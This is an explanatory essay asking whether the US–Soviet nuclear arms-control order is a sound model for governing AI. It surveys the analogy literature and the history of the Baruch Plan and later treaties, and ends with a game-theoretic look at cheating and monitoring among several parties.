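# Is the early US–Soviet nuclear order a suitable model for governing AI?

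## What does it mean to use the early nuclear age as a model for AI?

For several decades after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union had most of the world's nuclear weapons. They negotiated bans on nuclear testing, held summits on arms control, opened a crisis hotline, and backed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which most other countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often propose repeating this arrangement. They argue that the United States and China lead in AI, so the two should agree on limits for themselves and then make sure everyone else respects them. This is the two-power model, in which two leading states control a dangerous technology by agreeing to limit themselves and restrain everyone else.

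Critics answer that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is built by many organisations, most of them companies rather than governments, and that some publish their work for anyone to copy. They argue that the technology would therefore keep spreading even if two governments made such a bargain.

### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose abilities come from training. Its developer, the organisation that trains it, may be a company, a laboratory or a state body. During training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the program and adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A frontier model is among the most generally capable of its day, so a model that qualifies one year usually no longer does the next.

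Training takes processing power, called compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. The chips are housed in data centres. A developer's host state is any state whose law applies to the developer or its data centres. A developer can have more than one host state, since a company may have its headquarters in one country and its data centres in another.

Any scheme for controlling AI depends heavily on whether developers publish their models' weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights for anyone to download, making the model open-weight, it cannot recall the copies.

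### Who compares AI with the bomb

Of the fifty or more analogies for AI, the nuclear one appears to have prevailed, according to Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). *AI and the A-bomb*, by Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024), lists people who have used the analogy, including Elon Musk, who rated AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, and António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which opposes the analogy, also names Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as users.

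These people do not all have the same piece of history in mind. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort that built the bomb, to race towards advanced AI. A few months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Such a programme is meant to win a race, which is nearly the opposite of making a bargain with the rival. Hassabis and Guterres point instead to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has done so too, but he has also suggested a counterpart to the American agency that regulates nuclear power plants, which would be a matter of domestic law. The congressman Ro Khanna comes nearest to the two-power model. According to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald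 Trump* (2026), he wants an international AI treaty with inspections, explicitly modelled on the arms deals between Washington and Moscow. A long list of famous names is therefore weak evidence for the two-power model, because most of them are asking for something else.

The detailed proposals vary in the same way. "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 and in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, sorts the international ones into three groups. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed something like the NPT for chips, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could possess powerful ones. Altman and others want an expert body with wide powers of inspection. A third group would revive Cold War arms control and mutual vulnerability to stabilize the race between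 the United States and China. Belfield's proposal matches the half of the two-power model in which the powers restrain everyone else, and the arms-control proposal matches the half in which they restrain themselves. The Soviet–American order had both halves, so a proposal that copies only one needs separate reasons to think it can work alone.

### Template, warning, source of concepts

Using the nuclear age as a template means copying a past arrangement, as Khanna's treaty does. The arrangement will work for AI only if the new case resembles the old one in whatever made the arrangement work, which is a demanding condition.

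*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws three warnings for AI from the history of arms control, beginning with the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963. This warning is useful even if AI is nothing like a warhead, as long as negotiators could run into the same difficulty again.

History can also supply concepts. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth recalls that in 1953 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Game theorists of the time described a related problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects questioned separately would do better if both stayed silent, but neither can trust the other, so betrayal may be the more rational choice for each. Kluth applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic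 as well as to the United States and China. He then argues that AI is closer to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma can reach a stable pattern, which is how he interprets Cold War deterrence, whereas Chicken can end in a crash that neither driver chose. These concepts may help diplomats think more clearly, but they don't provide the text of a treaty.

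Some writers draw on only part of the nuclear record. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Ankit Panda (2026) thinks that people trying to verify limits on AI (to check that other parties are keeping an agreement) can learn from the long and difficult history of verifying limits on nuclear weapons. He advises defining terms carefully and starting the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. A reader can accept all of this without believing that the United States and China should decide the world's AI policy between them.

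*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys the scholarly part of this writing. Sophia Hatz ran keyword searches for English-language work in two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web, screened the titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She kept 43 works that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and whose main purpose was to offer insight into AI risk or governance.

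The literature comparing AI with nuclear technology covers four problem areas, and only part of it deals with bargains between two powers. The first area is the period when the bomb was only an idea or had just arrived. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI developer could not rely on secrecy to keep its rivals far behind. The second is security between competing states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure. The third is international institutions and agreements. The fourth is safety regulation within a single country, which draws on the oversight of nuclear power stations and the law on who pays for an accident.

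Hatz's central finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even if the two are not closely similar. The comparison provides concepts and cautionary lessons, and it widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. It failed, but governments once took it seriously, which makes it easier to raise equally radical ideas for AI.

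This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't support copying the two-power bargain. Hatz herself distinguishes the uses on her list from the direct transfer of a policy, which would require close similarity. Her finding doesn't establish that AI is similar enough, and the differences she records (intangible software, rapid progress, the dominance of private industry, the difficulty of monitoring) are much the same ones that critics of the template cite. Her selection rules also matter a little, because they excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations for AI. Those rules would tend to exclude a short article arguing only that the comparison fails, so the 43 works probably lean towards people who already thought the nuclear record worth studying.

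### What the template assumes

Copied as a design, the two-power bargain rests on four assumptions.

One is that few parties decide. If two governments hold nearly all of a dangerous technology, two signatures settle nearly all of the question.

Another is that the key input is scarce and countable. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and suppliers can keep track of both. Klyman and Piliero describe how the United States uses this in energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which agree not to enrich uranium themselves in exchange for reactor fuel. The critics in AI Frontiers call the non-proliferation regime, which tries to keep a technology from spreading to new holders, "essentially an export cartel". A cartel works only while its members control something that others can't get without them.

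The bargain also assumes that states own the technology. A government that agrees to cut its arsenal can order its own forces and laboratories to comply, without having to compensate shareholders or disappoint customers.

Finally, the technology has to be slow and expensive to copy. A country that wants the bomb must acquire reactors, centrifuges and scientists, and other countries' intelligence agencies are likely to notice. The delay gives the leading powers time to pressure the newcomer. South Korea and Taiwan both abandoned early weapons programmes after the United States offered security guarantees and market access and threatened to withdraw military support.

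Each assumption matters for a different reason, and one can fail while the others hold. The number of parties determines who has to sign. Ownership determines whether a signatory can keep its promises, and a countable input lets the other side check that it has. The cost of copying determines how long the agreement remains useful.

### The critics' argument, premise by premise

Klyman and Piliero, the *AI Frontiers* essay and the *Foreign Affairs* essay differ in emphasis, but their objections fit together into one argument:

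1. A bargain between two powers controls a technology only if few parties decide over it, its key input is scarce and countable, states own it, and copying it is slow and costly.
2. Many developers, in many countries, can build advanced AI.
3. AI has no input that suppliers can count and withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium.
4. Companies own most of the technology.
5. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copying the model is quick and cheap, and nobody can undo the release.
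6. Therefore a bargain between Washington and Beijing on the Soviet–American pattern would not control AI.

In support of premises 2 and 4, Klyman and Piliero report that firms around the world built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. The count is good evidence about who builds the models but weaker evidence about who could stop them from being built, because every one of those firms has a host state. It also covers notable models, a much wider class than frontier models, and the number of parties an agreement needs depends heavily on which class the agreement covers. The role of the host state is one reason why LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, advise governing AI at home before aiming for international frameworks.

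The critics disagree about premise 3. Klyman and Piliero concede that AI models, like bombs, depend on finite physical inputs. They estimate that the United States and China together hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and they think governments can control who gets it. The *AI Frontiers* essay disagrees. It acknowledges that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the making of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But it calls this concentration temporary, cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China, and adds that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. If Klyman and Piliero are right about compute, premise 3 is too strong, and the two leading states are in a position rather like the cartel's.

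Premise 5 is the hardest to dispute for models that are already public. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, quoted by Gibbons, says the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a released model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. It is less clear how much the spread of older models matters. According to AI Frontiers, the value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even the crudest bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This seems to favor the two-power model, because a copy of last year's AI system is worth less than a copy of last year's bomb. The *Foreign Affairs* essay counters that open models a short way behind the leaders may be good enough for most business, most crime and the core military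 uses. The answer therefore depends on which dangers an agreement is meant to prevent.

The critics also raise differences that have less to do with the choice of two powers. The *Foreign Affairs* essay stresses that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, but that makes every ambitious proposal harder, however many states it involves. AI's general usefulness is a bigger problem for the nuclear model. A nuclear power station can run without producing bomb-grade material, so inspectors can monitor the boundary between civilian and military use, whereas the same AI system could help one user design a drug and another make a neurotoxin.

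The critics' case depends most on premise 1, which they defend least. They argue at length that AI lacks the four features but say much less to show that a bargain needs all of them. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that the nuclear order worked less well than its admirers think. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built the bomb in spite of it, Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes largely because of the expense, and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the two powers came within a decision or two of war. This is a fair reason to admire the precedent less, but it is also a reason to doubt premise 1, since on the critics' own account an arrangement with all four features worked badly and still did some good. The Soviet–American bargain never achieved control in the sense of stopping everyone. If control means slowing the spread and making war between the leaders less likely,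 a bargain over AI might achieve some of that with fewer of the features, and the critics would have to show which of them it cannot do without. Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear playbook but still want Washington and Beijing to negotiate, on the ground that the two have the "pole position" in computing power and can decide between them what controls to put on advanced systems.

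## Did two powers govern nuclear technology in the 1940s?

Two powers did not govern nuclear technology in the 1940s. A phrase such as "the 1940s duopoly" combines the years of the American monopoly with the later period of US–Soviet agreements. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from July 1945 to August 1949, and it reached no agreement with the Soviet Union that limited either side's weapons. From the Soviet test of August 1949 until the British test of October 1952, exactly two states had the bomb, but they reached no agreement in those three years either. The agreements that people now hold up as a model came later: the hotline in 1963, the NPT in 1968 and the first limits on the two arsenals in 1972.

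In the 1940s the United States was ahead, the Soviet Union was catching up in secret, and every attempt at joint control failed. By the early 1970s the two countries had roughly equal arsenals, and they could agree on limits. Anyone who proposes a nuclear-style bargain over AI therefore has to say which of these situations the United States and China are in.

### A monopoly with junior partners

The United States built the bomb with British help. In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, barred the two governments from using the bomb against each other and required each to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with third parties. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans,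 two Britons and one Canadian would allocate scarce materials and equipment. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw from the work after the war.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the early control proposals written with AI in mind, describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks before an arms race began. They refused. In a note that September, published by Atomic Archive as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected informing the world about the bomb with a view to international control, agreed to keep working together after Japan's defeat, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

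The partnership soon weakened. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Gordon Arneson, a State Department adviser, later described what followed in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The British asked for help building reactors to make plutonium, and Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also put the American programme under state ownership, restricted sharing further. The allies also quarrelled over uranium ore. From July 1946 they split new supplies equally, which left Britain with more than it could use and the American programme short. In January 1948 they agreed on terms that gave the United States most of the uranium.

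Britain went ahead anyway and became the third nuclear state. America's closest ally, whose scientists had helped build the original bomb, thus ended the brief two-state period.

### The attempt to corner uranium

American and British officials hoped to prolong the monopoly by buying up the ore. In June 1944 the two governments created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium (a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material). General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, chaired it.

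The largest purchase came from the Belgian Congo. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, set out the terms in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (1944). The Congo's mining company would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, roughly 1,560 tonnes. Belgium also gave the two governments first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until ten years after the company completed the contract. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed in 1945 to withhold their supplies from the Soviet Union. The Trust was also trying to gain full control of Portugal's deposits, which Groves thought large enough for another country to use in extensive experiments.

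By December 1945 Groves believed the plan had largely worked. He reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the Trust countries controlled 97 per cent of the uranium coming from countries then producing it, and he judged Russian resources "far inferior". The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* records that, at the meeting that received his letter, he added that he had no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. Members heard that working the Soviet low-grade deposits would take a revolution in extraction technique. They reaffirmed a policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits worldwide.

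Yet the same letter contained good reasons to expect the monopoly to fail. The 97 per cent figure covered only current output. Groves estimated that the Trust countries held 35 per cent of the large, low-grade deposits that a government might develop if it ignored the expense, and that Russia and Argentina held the rest. He thought Russia could not exploit its ore unless it "completely disregarded" costs, and he wrote that controlling the whole world supply was impossible.

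Stalin did disregard the costs. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one. Donald Steury reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), published in the CIA's journal, that Soviet engineers often worked with ore containing as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the richest ore in Allied hands contained 50 per cent or more. By 1946 they were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

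The Soviet uranium shortage had been real. According to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*, the country had found no promising uranium deposits by June 1941 and entered the Cold War well behind the United States in prospecting and extraction. Steury agrees that poor ore held the Soviet programme back. Officials in Washington were wrong to assume that the shortage would stop the programme rather than slow it, and they kept assuming this after contrary evidence had arrived.

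Some of that evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there told Western intelligence that the plant had begun to make very pure calcium metal, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Shipping papers from the following July showed three rail cars of it leaving for a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and the calcium suggested two large plutonium reactors. But their estimates of Soviet ore reserves, based on pre-war geological surveys, were too low for a project of that size. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded in June 1947 that the Soviets had enough uranium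 metal for no more than a very small pilot reactor.

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb got worse as its analysts studied the question. In October 1946 they expected one between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the agency's director told Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, although the same memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), said that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. Analysts repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. William Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (2009), which draws on declassified records, reports that CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test.

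Some senior figures' forecasts had been even less accurate. Groves predicted that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years, and Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to Vince Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. Several scientists came closer. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz published an estimate of five in 1946. Bethe and Seitz also considered uranium, along with a country's motives, scientific talent and starting point. Many of the project's scientists had also met leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them just as able.

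### What the Soviet Union learned from the American project

Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project a year or two, though nobody can measure this exactly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information from it to Moscow, and Stalin decided to copy the American method rather than develop a separate one.

The American government also gave useful information away. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves, otherwise devoted to secrecy, had supported publication to justify the project's cost and define what people could safely discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem that had "poisoned" the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.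 Groves cut the reference from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

Steury explains that CIA analysts took the American programme as their timetable and fitted Soviet progress to it. This method left out spying, published information and the German scientists working in the Soviet Union, which the analysts had no good way to allow for. It also ignored the Soviets' certainty that a bomb could work, which he considers an incalculable advantage.

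The monopoly also gave the United States less power over its rival than many American officials expected. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, took up international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Several American generals argued for a preventive war or strike while the monopoly lasted, and so, by one listener's account, did the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was generally considered a pacifist. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Its planners did not know where many Soviet atomic sites were, and the Red Army could probably have overrun much of Europe in response. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to a war-weary public and to American overconfidence that the Soviet bomb was far off.

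### The plans of 1946

In November 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy in their *Agreed Declaration between the US, UK and Canada on Atomic Energy* (1945). Stalin accepted the idea in December, and the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. The commission had twelve members, so even the failed negotiations there were not formally between two powers.

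In November 1945, Bush proposed a plan in stages, starting with scientific exchange, moving on to inspections and a gradual sharing of practical knowledge, and ending with the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. State Department officials revised the plan so that a new stage could begin before the previous one had finished.

The most detailed scheme was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. A group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the plan. They thought inspection alone would not be enough, because if governments ran their own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was meant for power or for bombs. They proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the uranium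 and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. An inspector who found a secret national mine would then not have to prove its purpose, since the mine itself would break the rules.

Governments could still do research and run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. (The consultants wrongly believed that this was possible.) The Authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over materials, plants and finally its bombs in phases. The consultants did not set a date for the United States to stop making bombs.

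Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch announced a revised plan on 14 June 1946, with three important changes. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. Soviet resources would be surveyed before the United States gave up anything comparable. Private companies would keep the mining and refining that the consultants had assigned to the Authority.

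Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would still apply. Governments would consider how to check compliance only after the ban was in force, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history.

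### Who should go first

Baruch's dispute with Gromyko over the veto may have mattered least, although it attracted the most attention. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse anyway. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, similarly argued that once a state had violated the treaty, the others could act as they saw fit, including by declaring war, with or without a Security Council vote.

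The order of steps was a harder problem, because each plan left one side exposed partway through. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. If American leaders then abandoned the process, they would have a list of targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one.

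Wallace said the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their technical progress and of their ore, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the transition.

Alternating smaller concessions would have been difficult because the United States had bombs and factories to trade, while the Soviet Union had secrets. Those secrets would lose their value once the United States learned them, whereas the United States could keep its bombs until the last stage and then refuse to give them up.

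Neither side moved much in six months. In December Baruch pressed for a decision. Under his terms, as Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reports them, the treaty would set the stages of the transition and the Commission would decide when each was complete. That would have left the decision to a body in which the Soviet Union could usually count on only one other vote, Poland's. At the end of the month the Commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Despite the vote, the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and by early 1947 it was dead.

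### Why did the plans fail?

One explanation for the failure is incompetence. Truman gave a complicated subject to Baruch, who knew little about it and committed himself so publicly on the veto that he had little room to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe document much of this, but they think better policymaking would probably not have produced a deal. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed.

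They give more weight to two structural problems, the order of steps and a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown American planners where to strike. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

Another explanation is that neither government wanted the deal enough. Many American officials saw the bomb as the answer to the Soviet army's strength in Europe. They also expected to stay ahead for years, so an arms race seemed a distant problem. The mistake about uranium therefore hurt diplomacy too, because officials who expected a long lead had little reason to trade it away. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

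Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the evidence on the Soviet side is thinner, and a recollection after forty years is weak evidence of what Stalin might have accepted. Papers from Stalin's files, collected in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or desirable. The papers are consistent with Gromyko's account but support a weaker claim.

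Zaidi and Dafoe also list changes in history that might have allowed a deal. Most are drastic, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the Soviet Union being content with junior status. One that is particularly relevant to the two-power model is the two countries having equal nuclear and conventional strength. This might have made it easier to find a symmetrical bargain, in which each side gave up the same thing. On this view, the talks of 1946 failed partly because there were not yet two nuclear powers.

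### The agreements that came later

The combined US and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. France became the fourth nuclear state in February 1960 and China the fifth in October 1964. The main agreements of the following decades limited different things, and governments verified compliance in different ways.

| Agreement | Date | What it limited | How the parties checked it |
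|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1957 | Military use of civilian nuclear material under its safeguards | Material accounts, seals, cameras and visits by inspectors |
| Hotline | 1963 | Nothing; it was a teletype link for use in crises | No checking needed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own detection equipment |
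| NPT | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | IAEA inspections in non-nuclear member states |
| First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I) | 1972 | Long-range missile launchers, frozen for five years; missile defences | Satellites and other national means, with a promise not to interfere with them |
| SALT II | Signed 1979, never ratified | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | As in SALT I, with an agreed exchange of data |
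| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) | 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections, with permanent monitors at one missile plant in each country |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | Signed 1991, in force 1994 | 6,000 counted warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | On-site inspections, data exchanges, missile-test data and satellites |
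| New START | Signed 2010, in force 2011 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and satellites |

The NPT comes closest to the two-power model. In August 1967 American and Soviet diplomats submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. But non-nuclear states won additions to the text, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty also recognised five nuclear-weapon states rather than two, because it counted every country that had exploded a bomb before 1967. France and China did not join until 1992, and neither ever signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

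The conflict between transparency and security persisted, and negotiators often worked around it by restricting only the weapons and tests that each side could observe from outside. In early 1963 the United States wanted about seven on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for a ban on tests they could detect from a distance, which still allowed underground tests. SALT I similarly froze missile launchers because the two governments could count silos by satellite but not the warheads on each missile. Both then put more warheads on each missile, and their combined arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s.

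Intrusive inspections came with the INF Treaty, 41 years after Baruch's speech. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty. Equal arsenals were only part of what made these agreements possible. Satellites had allowed some checking without entry to the other country, and later the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to admit foreign inspectors.

The later order achieved more than any of the plans of 1946. The two governments eventually cut their arsenals deeply, and each could check the other's compliance. But these successes came after decades of building weapons, and after three other countries had acquired the bomb.

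### The nuclear order in 2026

Most of the limits that the two powers placed on themselves are gone. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, then left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. The pandemic stopped New START inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that no follow-on treaty limits American and Russian strategic nuclear forces.

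The NPT remains in force, but its members are struggling to agree on what it requires. Their review conference, meant to be held every five years, ended in May 2026 without consensus on a final document, even after the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The previous two conferences, in 2015 and 2022, also ended without consensus. Meanwhile, the nuclear-armed states are putting their effort into deterrence. The United States is expanding its missile defences, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a plan to enlarge France's arsenal.

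Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt superpower arms control to three nuclear "peers". The centre is launching a project on alternative approaches, so it has some interest in concluding that the old one no longer works, and China's arsenal is still much smaller than the American or Russian one. But the end of New START supports this doubt. Two of the main obstacles to extending the treaty's limits were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about the growing arsenal of China, which had never been a party to the treaty.

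## Why should two parties be easier to govern than many?

The objection from numbers assumes that an agreement becomes harder to keep as more parties join it. The usual explanation, from game theory, is that when no higher authority can enforce an agreement, parties keep it if each expects the others to notice cheating and respond. With more parties, cheating may take longer to notice, and the cheater may be harder to identify.

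### Cheating and patience

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by betraying the other. But rival states deal with each other year after year, so each can make its restraint depend on what the other did before.

Suppose that in every round two states choose whether to hold back their AI programmes or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races while the other holds back gets 5. Each state follows a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger. It holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, then races for ever.

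States also care less about later rounds than about the present one. With a discount factor, δ, of 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. A government that expects to lose office soon, or doubts that the agreement will last, has a low δ.

A state that holds back forever gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 in each of the k rounds before the other finds out and 1 in every round after that, for a discounted total of (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

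If the other side discovers cheating after one round, a discount factor of 0.50 is enough to sustain cooperation. With the same payoffs, the required factor rises to about 0.71 if discovery takes two rounds, 0.79 if it takes three, and 0.93 if it takes ten. Both states therefore need to be much more patient when detection is slow.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a more realistic setting. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the leading model gets ahead of safety. Each firm sees the other's progress only when the other deploys a model, so a firm that breaks the agreed pace builds a lead before its rival can react. If the risk is low, both firms prefer to race even when this lag is very short. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain restraint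 however long the lag is. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain restraint only if the lag is short enough, and placing outside evaluators inside the firms could shorten it.

The payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 are also open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race to artificial general intelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma, because racing increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race. If racing is bad for the racer, a state should hold back even without a threat of retaliation, so the number of parties matters much less. But every government capable of racing would have to believe that racing is bad for it, and the more such governments there are, the more likely it is that one disagrees.

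### What changes with more parties

The number of parties is not in the formula δᵏ ≥ 0.5, but it matters because adding parties can increase k and can make the threat of retaliation less believable.

A large shipment of advanced chips might disappear, or someone might anonymously release a model more powerful than the agreement allows. If only two states could have done it, the innocent one knows that the other did. With twenty possible culprits, each innocent state has nineteen suspects and may need several more rounds to find the right one. Each may also leave the expensive work of monitoring to the others. Even after they identify the cheat, retaliating by racing would also harm the eighteen or so other states that kept their word, so a cheat may reasonably expect them to hesitate.

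Having many parties may be a problem mainly when they can't see what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology but cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, none goes beyond a definite point, however many firms there are. The last firm still running would choose to stop there, the second-to-last firm knows this, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, two firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain.

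Monitoring also takes more work when there are more parties. If every party inspects every other, n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two parties form one pair and twenty form 190.

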